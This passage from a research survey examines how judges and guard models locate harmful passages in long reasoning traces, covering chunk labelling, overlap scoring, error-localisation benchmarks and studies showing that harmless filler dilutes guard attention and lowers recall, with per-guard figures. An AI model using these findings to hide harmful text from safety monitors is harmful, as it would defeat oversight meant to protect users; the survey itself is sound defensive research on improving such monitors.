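To test the method, three experts divided and labelled 200 traces, and the team compared each automatic method with the experts' consensus. GPT-4o's chunk boundaries had an F1 of 91% and its labels were 89% accurate. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, scored 89% on boundaries and 82% on labels. Two methods based on BERT, a much older and smaller language model, scored 41% and 46% on boundaries. Large general-purpose models are therefore quite good at finding the boundaries between steps in a trace, at least with detailed instructions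 and these six categories.

These results look much better than those from *HarmThoughts*, but the tasks differ. GPT-4o receives the whole trace, chooses from six labels instead of 16, and can group related sentences. Label accuracy also gives more weight to common labels than macro F1 does. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from using chunks.

Larger chunks can partly solve the disclaimer problem. If a model warns that something is illegal and then immediately explains how to do it, both parts may end up in one harmful chunk. But *SafeRBench* has no label for an empty disclaimer. When the warning forms its own chunk, the natural label is "norm violation flag", which raises the model's score for ethical self-regulation even if instructions come right after it. *HarmThoughts* would put the same warning in its harmful group.

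Labelled chunks also make it possible to measure how much of a trace is harmful. Gao and colleagues define risk density as

risk density = tokens in harmful chunks / all tokens in the trace

A trace of 120 tokens with 12 in harmful chunks has a risk density of 10%. *SafeRBench* tested 19 reasoning models on 1,128 harmful queries and found average densities from 1.9% for Qwen3-32B to 41% for the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model. The 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 averaged 23%. All are well below the 69% of sentences that are harmful in *HarmThoughts*, partly because *SafeRBench* includes traces in which the model behaved safely. The averages don't show whether the harm is spread evenly or concentrated in a few traces, but their range suggests that localisation will differ greatly between models.

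Larger units are less precise. A reviewer who gets a harmful chunk of ten sentences may still have to work out which two matter, and a detector gets full credit for flagging the chunk even if it doesn't identify those two. Scoring the exact text avoids this but creates other problems.

### Scoring the overlap

Researchers who study abusive comments have scored exact passages for years. Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*, use a measure from a 2021 competition on finding toxic passages. Let T be the set of positions in the truly toxic text and Y the set of positions that the detector marks. Then

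precision = |Y ∩ T| / |Y|

recall = |Y ∩ T| / |T|

and F1 combines the two in the usual way, which simplifies to

F1 = 2|Y ∩ T| / (|Y| + |T|)

The competition calculated F1 by counting characters, while token-level F1 counts tokens. If a text has no toxic passage, the competition's rule gives a score of 1 for marking nothing and 0 for marking anything.

Suppose a harmful passage is 40 tokens long. One detector marks a 200-token paragraph that contains it. Its recall is 1, its precision is 40/200 = 0.20, and its F1 is 80/240 = 0.33. Another detector marks only 10 tokens, all inside the passage. Its precision is 1, its recall is 10/40 = 0.25, and its F1 is 20/50 = 0.40.

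The second detector has the higher token-level F1, although many reviewers would prefer the first. A reviewer can read a 200-token paragraph in under a minute and will see the whole harmful passage. The second detector's ten tokens might lead them to the right place, or might be a fragment that makes no sense. Someone deleting harmful text automatically has different priorities, because the first detector would remove 160 harmless tokens and the second would leave 30 harmful ones. Token-level F1, like any F1, combines both kinds of error into one number, so it doesn't show which kind a detector makes.

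Token-level F1 at least gives a low score to a detector that marks everything, unlike F1 on a balanced set of traces. If a 4,000-token trace contains a 40-token harmful passage, marking the whole trace gives a token-level F1 of only 2%.

Results on abusive comments give some idea of what a good score is. When Schouten and colleagues trained BERT to mark toxic passages and told the system which comments were toxic, it scored 64% on one dataset and 75% on the other. When they trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, it scored 26% and 43%. Ready-made lists of abusive words scored higher than BERT did on unfamiliar data, at up to 46% and 47%. A detector for reasoning traces could easily show a similar drop on unfamiliar data, and word lists probably wouldn't work there because a dangerous method can consist entirely of ordinary words.

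### What TRACE's evidence score measures

The best published token-level F1 for guard models on reasoning traces is much lower, at 14.9%. In *TRACE*, Wu and colleagues report this score for the evidence given by YuFeng-XGuard-8B, whose verdicts on the traces had an F1 of 84.3%. For a single 40-token passage, a detector could score near 15% by marking a block of about 500 tokens around it or by marking only three of its tokens, and either would be poor localisation. But there are good reasons to think that the 14.9% doesn't really measure localisation.

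The guards didn't mark any text. Only four of the 18 write explanations, and Wu and colleagues compared the words in these explanations with passages that the labelling models had quoted. In one published example, YuFeng-XGuard describes a prompt as asking the model to simulate an unrestricted persona. This accurately describes part of the prompt but shares few words with it. A guard can identify the right passage and still get a low score because it described the passage in its own words.

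The comparison also treats the explanation and the quotations as bags of tokens, ignoring word order and position. An explanation therefore gets some credit for any words it shares with the quotations, including common ones such as "the" and "to", even if it's about a different part of the trace.

The score can fall further when an item has several correct quotations. Each item can have up to three, one from each labelling model that agreed with the majority. The formula puts them all into one bag rather than picking the best match. Suppose the three models each quoted a different 40-token passage, and each passage was enough to show that the trace was unsafe. A guard that copied one of them perfectly would get 80/160 = 0.50. If the score used only the closest quotation, the same guard would get 1.

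Finally, the average includes safe traces, which make up 54% of the set and have no harmful passage to find. For these, the labelling models had to quote text showing that the trace was safe. The right quotation is often unclear, since a trace is usually safe because of what it leaves out.

The pattern of scores supports this reading. YuFeng-XGuard-8B scored 11.7% on prompts, 13.7% on answers and 14.9% on traces, whereas its verdicts scored highest on prompts and lowest on traces. If the measure captured how well the guard locates harmful text, we would expect the highest scores on prompts, which are usually much shorter than traces. The smallest version of the guard (0.6B) scored 13.1% on traces, less than 2 points below the 8B version, although its verdicts were nearly 8 points worse.

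None of this means the guards are good at locating harmful text. In one published case, the guard Octopus correctly called a prompt, trace and answer unsafe, but its explanations cited the wrong evidence. *TRACE* shows that a guard's explanation is a poor substitute for a quotation. To measure how well guards locate harm, researchers would need to have them copy the harmful text word for word, then compare each quotation with the closest accepted passage, using only unsafe traces.

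### Finding mistakes in reasoning

There is more evidence on a related task, finding the step where a piece of reasoning or an agent's work went wrong. The text is equally long and the part to find may be equally short, but safety training should matter less, since a judge has no reason to refuse to read a faulty proof.

In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 traces on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The traces average 4,418 tokens, and the team divided each into sections by subtask, 16 on average. Human experts marked the sections that contained errors. Language models then had to list every faulty section.

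The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, had an average F1 of 41%. It found 57% of the faulty sections, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones, with DeepSeek-R1 scoring 28% and o1-preview 27%. The best process reward model, a type of model trained to score individual steps of reasoning, scored 29%. All of these models are now old, so the scores mainly show how well models did this task in early 2025.

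The pattern of which errors models missed may be more lasting. Most models were best at recognising calculation errors and worst at recognising strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, scored 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors. A reader can often check a calculation on the spot, but a bad strategy may look reasonable until later in the trace. Empty disclaimers are hard to detect for much the same reason.

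He et al. also found that models were worse at criticising their own reasoning than other models' reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own traces. This is a reason to be careful about using a model to find harmful passages in its own transcripts, although the gap may differ for harm or for newer models.

TRAIL (2025) provides 148 agent traces with human labels for diagnosing what went wrong. The newest scores come from *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used a different set of agent runs. It tested whether language models could name the step where the decisive mistake happened in each of 126 failed runs. GPT-5.5 was right in 45% of the runs, compared with 12% for random guessing and 21% for the best method that used only the structure of the run. In separate tests, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50%.

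The difference between 45% and 50% is only six of the 126 runs, so these results don't establish that the newer models are better. Zhao and colleagues couldn't distinguish GPT-5.5 from the next three models on their main list either. They also cut each step to 1,500 characters before showing it to the models, which may have removed some of the evidence. Other prompting methods, such as having the model locate the passage by repeatedly halving the search range, rarely helped.

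The *CatchBench* task is easier in one respect than finding harm in ordinary transcripts. The models were told that every run had failed and that there was one step to find, so they didn't have to determine whether anything was wrong. But the scoring is strict. A model that names the step just after the mistake gets no credit, even though a reviewer who started reading there would probably find the mistake quickly.

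## How harmless text around a passage hides it from guard models

A guard model that flags a harmful passage shown alone can miss the same passage in a long text. Much of this loss in detection comes from dilution, where the passage makes up a smaller share of what the guard reads. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured the loss in 13 guards, looked for its cause inside six of them, and tried to reduce it without retraining.

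### The test and its control

Chen and colleagues took prompts and responses, already labeled "safe" or "unsafe", from 17 public safety datasets. Most of these passages were short. Depending on the dataset, prompts averaged 8 to 182 words and responses 60 to 272.

For filler, the team cut English Wikipedia articles into chunks of up to 2,048 characters. They ran a group of guards on every chunk and threw out any that one or more guards flagged as unsafe. They then placed the passages in this filler to make 30,400 texts at eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words. Each passage came at the start, at the end, or a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through.

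The filter makes it unlikely that a guard returns "unsafe" because the filler itself is harmful. But it also selects text that guards readily classify as safe, which may hide a harmful passage better than ordinary text would.

Adding filler makes the text longer and the harmful passage a smaller share of it, and a guard could fail for either reason. To separate the two effects, the team built a control set of 8,800 texts by repeating an unsafe passage until it reached the same eight lengths, which keeps the harmful share at 100%. If length were the whole problem, recall would fall as much with repetition as with filler.

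The guards' mean recall on unsafe passages fell much less with repetition of the passage than with harmless filler around it. With filler, recall dropped from 76.0% at 256 words to 25.1% at 32,768. With repetition, it dropped from 85.4% to 67.5%. If the effects of length and dilution simply add up, length accounts for about a third of the loss with filler and dilution for the rest.

That split is rough. A guard that reads hundreds of copies of a passage has hundreds of chances to detect it, which could hide some of the effect that length has on detecting a single copy. But some of the loss under repetition probably comes from texts too long for a guard to process at all.

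There is other evidence that length alone lowers accuracy. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) gave general-purpose models problems with filler between the facts and the question. Even when they blocked the model from using any of the 30,000 filler tokens, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on school mathematics and 50 points on coding. In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) lengthened reasoning questions with repetition as a control and also found that accuracy fell with length. These tasks are harder than labelling a text, and the models are old, so I don't expect the effect to be the same size in guard models.

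### Differences between guards

The table shows ten of the guards' recall on unsafe passages in filler, and their false positive rate at the greatest length.

| Guard | Recall, 256 words (%) | Recall, 4,096 words (%) | Recall, 32,768 words (%) | False positive rate, 32,768 words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 83.7 | 81.3 | 68.9 | 20.1 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 87.0 | 50.3 | 22.2 |
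| GuardReasoner-8B | 88.4 | 63.3 | 44.5 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9 | 80.0 | 33.5 | 4.8 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 83.0 | 70.1 | 32.4 | 5.4 |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64.4 | 17.1 | 25.1 | 15.0 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 66.1 | 25.9 | 14.5 | 1.8 |
| LlamaGuard-4-12B | 55.5 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 1.4 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 13.7 | 0.1 | 43.1 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A guard's score on short text is a weak predictor of its score on long text. WildGuard was slightly better than gpt-oss-safeguard at 256 words, but at 4,096 words, an ordinary length for a reasoning trace, it caught 14% of unsafe passages while gpt-oss-safeguard caught 81%. YuFeng-XGuard, the best guard on *TRACE*, lost more than half its recall by 32,768 words.

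ShieldGemma's recall of zero at 16,384 and 32,768 words may reflect texts that were too long for it to read in full. According to *AgentDoG* (2026), a study of guards for AI agents, ShieldGemma can read at most 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words. But a 4,096-word text should fit, and ShieldGemma had already lost most of its recall at that length.

Mean recall on safe items changed by only 1.3 points between the shortest and longest texts because two opposite trends nearly cancelled out. Most guards labelled more safe items correctly as the text grew, because they called almost everything safe. Four guards, including WildGuard, got worse, which Chen and colleagues attribute to garbled output. At 32,768 words, up to 40% of a guard's responses contained no readable verdict, and they counted these as errors. WildGuard's 43% false positive rate therefore consists mostly of unreadable responses.

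It isn't clear why gpt-oss-safeguard was least affected. Writing out its reasoning may help, but GuardReasoner and NemotronReasoning-4B do that too, and their recall fell by 44 and 63 points.

### Share, position and the kind of filler

Recall fell as the unsafe passage made up less of the text. When the passage made up at least half the words, guards flagged 73.7% of prompts and 83.5% of responses. When it made up less than 0.5%, they flagged 31.7% and 33.6%. A 40-word passage is less than 0.5% of any trace longer than 8,000 words. Most of the texts with the smallest shares were also the longest, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dilution the way the repetition control does.

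Guards also did better when the passage was at the very start or end of the text than when it was in between, and the gap widened with length. Between 256 and 16,384 words, it grew from 7 to 31 points for prompts and from almost nothing to 18 points for responses. In responses, the start was the best position at every length, while the end was little better than the middle. Chen and colleagues think guards rely mainly on safety cues at the beginning of a reply. This is a problem for checking reasoning traces, where a model may discuss a request harmlessly for several pages before it writes anything harmful. The effect varied a lot between guards. At 8,192 and 16,384 words, the gap was 38 to 44 points for GuardReasoner, YuFeng-XGuard and NemotronReasoning, but position had fairly little effect on gpt-oss-safeguard and PolyGuard.

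In *LongGuard*, filler on the same subject as the passage hid it slightly less well than random filler did, with mean recall 2 to 4 points higher. The paper attributes this to related text keeping the guard model sensitive to the risky subject. Levy and colleagues similarly found that unrelated text usually hurt their models' performance more than related text did.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) got a different result with five guards: three versions of LlamaGuard and two general-purpose gpt-oss models instructed to act as guards. The team added five Wikipedia documents to each of 6,795 harmful requests, as a search tool might. This changed the guards' verdicts on 10.9% of the requests, and 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. When the guards judged responses instead, 8.4% of verdicts changed, and for four of the five guards,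 random documents caused slightly fewer changes than relevant ones. The results of that comparison were mixed for requests.

In She and colleagues' tests, a single document also caused most of the changes, and going from one document to ten added few more. They conclude that length is unlikely to be the main cause. In *LongGuard*, however, recall kept falling as filler accumulated. The format may explain the difference. She and colleagues put the request in a standard template next to the documents, which still identified the request for a guard, whereas nothing marks a passage in the middle of *LongGuard*'s filler. Ten documents is also a short text compared with those in *LongGuard*.

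The two studies agree on the direction of the errors. She and colleagues found that adding documents mostly corrected the verdict on harmless requests that guards tend to flag by mistake. Encyclopaedia text seems to make guards more likely to answer "safe", whether or not that is correct. Telling the guard to ignore the documents usually reduced the number of changed verdicts, but for four of the five guards judging requests, a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse.

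Wikipedia isn't the only kind of text that hides a passage. Chen and colleagues repeated their test on six guards with three other fillers:

| Filler | Recall, 256 words (%) | Recall, 32,768 words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations with chatbots | 68.7 | 27.3 |
| Computer code | 83.7 | 49.0 |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7 | 38.7 |

There were only about 50 unsafe passages at each length, so the differences between fillers are uncertain, but the fall is large with all three. None of the fillers is a reasoning trace, where the same model writes both the harmless text and the harmful passage, usually about the same request. The small benefit of related filler suggests that dilution might be a little weaker in real traces, but a trace can also contain warnings and justifications that mislead a guard in ways that Wikipedia text can't.

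### From attention to verdict

Guard models, like other language models, gather information from a text through attention. As the model processes a token, each of its attention heads (an eight-billion-parameter model has about a thousand) assigns a weight to every token available to it and takes a weighted average of the information stored at those tokens. The weights sum to 1, so more weight on the harmless text leaves less for everything else.

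Chen and colleagues measured attention weights in six guard models at the last token before the verdict. Averaged over all heads and layers, attention to the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, while attention to the filler rose. With repeated passages, attention to harmful text rose instead.

The next step is the decision margin. A guard computes a score, or logit, for each word it could output next, and the team subtracted the score for "safe" from the score for "unsafe":

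margin = score("unsafe") − score("safe")

A guard labels a text "unsafe" when its margin is positive. With filler, the margins on unsafe texts shrank in all six guards, and many fell below zero in several guards. With repetition, most guards' margins stayed level or rose slightly. This suggests the 18-point loss of recall under repetition came largely from the seven guards outside this analysis.

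To check whether these changes are related, Chen and colleagues averaged attention, margin and recall for each guard at each length, giving 48 data points. After they adjusted for length, attention still correlated with margin (0.65) and margin with recall (0.83). This evidence is weaker than it looks because the adjustment removes the effect of length but not differences between guards. A few guards that score high on all three measures could produce much of the correlation. The team says the result is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it.

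Their intervention is more convincing. Using texts of 8,192 words or more, they blocked the guards' attention to parts of the input and compared three conditions:

- With the whole text visible, the guards flagged 47.8% of the unsafe texts.
- With only the unsafe passage and the guard's standard instructions visible, they flagged 70.2%.
- With only an equal amount of random filler visible in place of the passage, they flagged 24.0%.

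Removing the filler recovered much of the lost recall, but shortening the guards' input alone did not. The input in the 24.0% condition contained no harmful passage, so that figure is closer to a false positive rate than to recall. Some of the 47.8% may likewise be correct verdicts triggered by something other than the harmful passage.

The six guards averaged 79% at 256 words, and about 40% at 16,384 words and 29% at 32,768 in the main test. The 47.8% therefore presumably comes from a different selection of texts, so we can't say exactly how much removing the filler reduced the loss.

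The analysis covered only guards in which every layer attends to the whole text. The six it covered do not include gpt-oss-safeguard, the guard that lost least. According to OpenAI, half the layers in the gpt-oss models attend only to a window of 128 tokens, and each head can assign some of its attention weight to no token. We don't know whether either feature protects the guard from dilution.

### Why attention spreads out

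An invented example shows how harmless text can take attention away from a passage. A head gives each token a score, and a function called softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights sum to 1. Suppose a text has n tokens, of which k belong to the harmful passage, and each passage token scores Δ higher than each filler token. The passage's share of the attention is then

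share = k·e^Δ / (k·e^Δ + n − k)

If a 50-token passage has an advantage of Δ = 3, each of its tokens gets about 20 times the weight of a filler token, and together they count as much as 1,004 filler tokens.

- In a text of 256 tokens, the passage's share is 1,004 / (1,004 + 206), or 83%.
- In a text of 32,768 tokens, it is 1,004 / (1,004 + 32,718), or 3%.

The attention head still distinguishes the passage from the filler just as well, but there is much more filler, and each filler token gets a little weight.

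Doubling the advantage to 6 raises the share in the long text from 3% to 38%. One way to double it is to lower the temperature, a number that divides every score before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every difference between scores.

*LongGuard* measured a 3- to 5-fold fall, much smaller than the 28-fold fall in this example. One likely reason is that the measurement averages over many heads, some of which distinguish the passage much more sharply than others. With an advantage of 6, for instance, the share falls only from 99% to 38%. The guard's own instructions also take up some attention at every length. So the example shows that attention to the passage falls, but it shouldn't be used to estimate how much a real guard loses.

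Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that some spreading is unavoidable. If the highest and lowest scores in a head never differ by more than δ, and θ is the temperature, then no token's weight can exceed

(1/n)·e^(δ/θ)

This limit goes to zero as n grows. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the team measured an average δ, the spread between the highest and lowest scores, of 5.7 in the heads of Gemma 2B and 5.8 in those of Gemma 7B. With a spread of 5.7, a 50-token passage in a text of 32,768 tokens could get at most about 31% of a head's attention, even if every passage token had the highest score and every filler token the lowest. But one head in Gemma 7B had a spread of nearly 33, far more than it would need to focus on the passage at this length.

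A head needs a larger advantage to keep the same share of its attention on the passage as the text grows. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that the required advantage grows with the logarithm of the text's length. In the example, the head needs an advantage of 1.4 to keep half its attention on the passage in a text of 256 tokens, and 6.5 in a text of 32,768. Each doubling of the text adds about 0.7 to the required advantage.

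Research on search has found the same pattern. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a small language model to pick out the one relevant document from a large collection in its input. As the collection grew from 500 documents to 10,000 (about a million tokens), the relevant document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The total size of that output fell by only about a third, but nearly all of it now came from the wrong documents. The model's success rate dropped from 96% to almost zero.

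Multiplying the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the collection size raised the success rate on the largest collection to about 17%. Letting attention heads put weight on nothing instead, as the gpt-oss models do, raised it to only 2.5%. This feature therefore probably doesn't explain gpt-oss-safeguard's robustness, although finding a document is a different task from judging a text.

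### Sharpening the heads that find the passage

Chen and colleagues lowered the temperature in only a few heads, because lowering it everywhere would disturb heads unrelated to finding harmful text. They built on *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which found that fewer than 5% of a model's heads are mainly responsible for copying facts from a long text. Switching those heads off made the models miss facts in the text and make up their own, while switching off random heads did much less damage.

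Chen and colleagues found similar attention heads in the six guard models they examined. The 5% of heads that attended most to the unsafe passage accounted for 28% to 52% of all the attention it received. To choose heads for sharpening, they compared each head's attention per token on the passage with its attention per token on the filler, and picked heads that ranked high at every length.

Broadly the same attention heads ranked highest in each guard model and in the general-purpose model its developers had started from, but in the guard those heads accounted for a larger share of the attention to the passage. Safety training seems to strengthen heads that already find relevant text rather than create new ones.

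The team multiplied the selected heads' attention to the passage by 2, 4 and 8. Recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, while the same change to random heads gave no useful gain. This shows that the selected heads affect the verdict, but the gain is small compared with the 22 points from hiding the filler. The method also requires knowing where the passage is, which is unknown when a guard is in ordinary use.

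Attention-head sharpening avoids that requirement. It applies a temperature below 1 to the selected heads, which increases whatever advantage the passage already has. The full procedure works as follows:

1. Run the guard normally, and keep the verdict if it is "unsafe".
2. Otherwise, look up the best settings for a text of this length and type (prompt or response). The settings are the share of heads to sharpen and the temperature. For some lengths, the best choice may be to change nothing.
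3. Run the guard again with those heads sharpened, and use the new verdict.

Chen and colleagues used 70% of their passages to choose the settings and the other 30% to test them. They also tested the settings on two sets of reasoning-model output, one from the Qwen Team and one from ReasoningShield. They had lengthened these outputs with Wikipedia text to between 1,000 and 16,000 words. The table gives averages for the six guards.

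| Test set | F1, unmodified (%) | F1, sharpened (%) | False positive rate, unmodified (%) | False positive rate, sharpened (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages in filler | 64.9 | 76.4 | 16.9 | 21.9 |
| Qwen Team outputs in filler | 51.8 | 71.4 | 26.3 | 20.4 |
| ReasoningShield traces in filler | 53.6 | 68.8 | 24.9 | 15.8 |

The weakest guards gained most. On passages in filler, NemotronGuardV2's F1 rose from 48% to 75%, while PolyGuard's rose from 81% to 82%. On the ReasoningShield traces, PolyGuard got slightly worse. (Splitting the text into chunks gave larger average gains than sharpening.)

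The lower false positive rates on reasoning output are odd, because the procedure never overturns an "unsafe" verdict and so can't correct a real false alarm. Presumably, some first runs gave no readable verdict, which the scoring counts as an error, and a second run fixed them. That is useful but separate from finding diluted passages. On passages in filler, the guards flagged five more harmless items in every hundred, which would be a serious problem in ordinary traffic.

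Sharpening also recovers only part of the loss. At 32,768 words, the best single setting raised the six guards' average F1 from 40% to 56%, still far below the 83% they scored at 256 words. Stronger sharpening can also lower F1, which fell from 83% to 79% at 256 words with a temperature of 0.1 on 10% of heads. Veličković and colleagues give a reason to expect this: a head sometimes scores the wrong token highest, and a very low temperature then puts nearly all the weight on that token.

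This problem could get worse in very long transcripts. In Gollapudi and colleagues' largest collection, even in the best layer, a head ranked the relevant document first for only 14% of queries. For the other 86%, sharpening that layer's attention would have directed more of it to the wrong document.

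## Position in the transcript, and judges reading very long ones

The guards in *LongGuard* detected harmful passages better at the start or end of a text than in the middle. Position also affects how well general-purpose language models perform, but studies disagree about which positions are hardest. Much of the evidence comes from tests in which a model has to find an ordinary fact rather than something harmful.

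### Needle tests

A needle test puts a short piece of text (the needle) into a long stretch of filler (the haystack) and asks the model about it. The tester varies the length of the filler and the depth of the needle, from 0% at the start to 100% at the end, and scores the model at each combination. The slides *LLM Context Length Testing* summarise an early version from 2023, in which GPT-4 had to retrieve one fact at 15 depths and 15 lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. In long texts, it began to miss facts placed between 10% and 50% of the way through.

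*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of position. It tested models on 2,655 questions, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. Accuracy was usually highest when that passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. In the worst cases, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored below the 56% it achieved when answering from memory, without any passages.

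Liu and colleagues also asked models to look up an entry in a list of up to 300 random codes. The models were almost perfect when the question came both before and after the list. A question that comes only at the end can't affect how a model processes the list before it. But repeating the question made little difference when models had to answer questions from passages. Stating the policy both before and after a transcript is easy to try with a judge, but it may not help much when the judge has to interpret what it reads.

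Later work found a different pattern. *HELMET* (2024) tested texts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with text near the end. In long texts, they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start.

Strong models now get near-perfect scores on the simple needle test, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). The test is easy partly because the question often shares words with the needle. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed this shortcut, so models had to connect the two by meaning. For instance, a text might mention that someone lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question might ask who has been to Paris. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models scored less than half as high as they had on short texts. When the connection was harder to make, length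 mattered more than position.

Looking for harm is more like this second kind of test, since a safety policy rarely uses the same words as the passage that breaks it. But even easy tasks can get harder with length. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) found that 18 models became less reliable on deliberately simple tasks as the input grew.

### What the filler contains

Position matters much more with some kinds of filler than with others. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school mathematics problem in the middle or at the end of up to 64,000 tokens of filler. When the filler was other problems with worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the target problems at the end and 8% of those in the middle. When the filler was encyclopaedia and news text, the model did slightly better in the middle than at the end.

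Across the first five models in the study, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the filler problems, so the models had probably often solved the wrong problem. The test is a little unfair because it isn't obvious which of many similar problems the model should solve. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results may partly reflect interference from similar questions rather than position.

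They also tested four newer models from the same developers. Three of these scored almost the same in the middle as at the end when the filler had worked solutions. But when the filler was unanswered problems, all four scored 16 to 56 percentage points lower in the middle. Each score comes from only 50 problems, so the smaller differences could be chance.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that models fail to find a fact mostly because of competing text and rarely because of length. Five small open models had to find a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821". When the filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96% to 100% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When the filler was other statements about secret codes, its accuracy fell to 11% to 21% at 8,000 tokens and above.

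Most of the loss came from statements that gave a different code for the same thing. Some of it was unavoidable, because the text gave no way to tell which code was right. Still, the result helps explain why a model can pass a needle test with irrelevant filler and fail one with more realistic text.

Liu also casts doubt on the evidence from Du and colleagues that length alone lowers accuracy. When Liu used their method of blocking the filler on Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell by 46 points, but it didn't fall when the model could read the same filler. Blocking the filler leaves a long gap between the needle and the question, of a kind that doesn't occur in training, and the gap itself may lower accuracy.

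But length alone can do harm. On a general-knowledge exam, adding about 4,000 tokens of blank space lowered the same model's accuracy from 59% to 36%. Judging a transcript requires more than retrieving a fact, so neutral text may also make a judge less accurate. *LongGuard* measured large losses in guard models with filler from Wikipedia.

### Picking harmful sentences from a list

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested how the position of harmful text affects whether a model detects it. They randomly mixed harmful and harmless sentences from three datasets of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments, mostly from social media. They numbered the sentences and asked a model to return the numbers of the harmful ones. The lists were 600 to 6,000 tokens long, and 5% to 50% of the text was harmful. They tested 128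 random lists for each setting.

The experiments used three small open models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Qwen and Mistral can read longer texts, and their results at 15,000 and 30,000 tokens followed the same patterns. Random lists let researchers change one thing at a time, but they have no train of thought, so a model can't use the surrounding sentences to work out what a sentence is for.

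#### How much of the list is harmful

The models did best when about 25% of the text was harmful. The team suggests that models have a built-in prior for how common harm is. But this result is based on macro F1, which changes with the base rate even when a detector's behaviour doesn't.

Suppose a detector always catches 70% of harmful sentences and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Its macro F1 is 66% when 5% of sentences are harmful, and 80% when either 25% or 50% are. So we would expect scores to rise and then level off even if the models were equally good at every harm level.

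Recall is more informative here. It kept rising as the harmful share went from 5% to 50%, so the models did find harmful sentences more easily when they were more common. This is discouraging for ordinary transcripts, where harm is usually much rarer than 5%. When the team held the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, recall and precision both fell.

#### How many, but not which

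The models were better at estimating how much of a list was harmful than at identifying the harmful sentences. When given one sentence at a time, they flagged far too many. Llama 3 caught 89% of the hateful sentences in the hate-speech dataset, but it flagged 71% of all the sentences when only 38% were hateful. When given a list, it flagged roughly the right share but missed more of the harmful sentences.

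A model can flag the right number of sentences and still choose them badly, because the total is correct whenever false alarms equal misses. If 12 of 50 sentences are harmful and a model flags 12, of which 7 are harmful, its total is correct, but it has missed 5 harmful sentences and wrongly flagged 5 others. A judge that correctly reports that about a quarter of a transcript is harmful may therefore be unreliable at identifying the harmful passages.

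#### Explicit and implicit harm

The models were better at finding explicit harm, which uses openly abusive words, than implicit harm, which a reader has to infer. Even when judging single sentences from a balanced set of offensive and inoffensive ones, Qwen caught 87% of the explicitly offensive sentences but 59% of the implicitly offensive ones. Ghorbanpour and Fraser found the same tendency in lists of 1,500 tokens.

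Dangerous passages in reasoning traces often consist of plain technical language, so they are probably closer to implicit harm in this respect. But the datasets contain only abusive language, and recognising an indirect insult may be weak evidence that a model can recognise a dangerous method.

#### Position in the list

To test position, the team used lists of 1,500 tokens that were 25% harmful, and put all the harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third. Models generally did best when the harmful sentences were in the first third and worst when they were in the last. Mistral was the exception, and did slightly better with the middle third than the first on two of the three datasets.

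When harmful sentences make up a quarter of the list and are all placed within one third of it, about three in four sentences in that third are harmful, so the task isn't much like looking for one harmful sentence. The answer format may also favour harmful sentences near the start. Models had to give sentence numbers in ascending order, so a model that flagged some harmless sentences early and then stopped after a plausible number of answers would miss harmful sentences near the end. The team didn't test this explanation.

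Numbering the sentences was a sensible choice, because models are surprisingly bad at working out positions for themselves. In *The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 27% of the time when asked for the second-to-last letter in a list of four. On lists of 20 letters, Qwen3.5-9B was right 84% of the time when counting from the start and 16% when counting from the end. Reasoning first helped larger models considerably. Anyone who asks a judge where the harm is should probably number the transcript's steps, so that the judge only has to copy a number.

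### Judges reading hundreds of thousands of tokens

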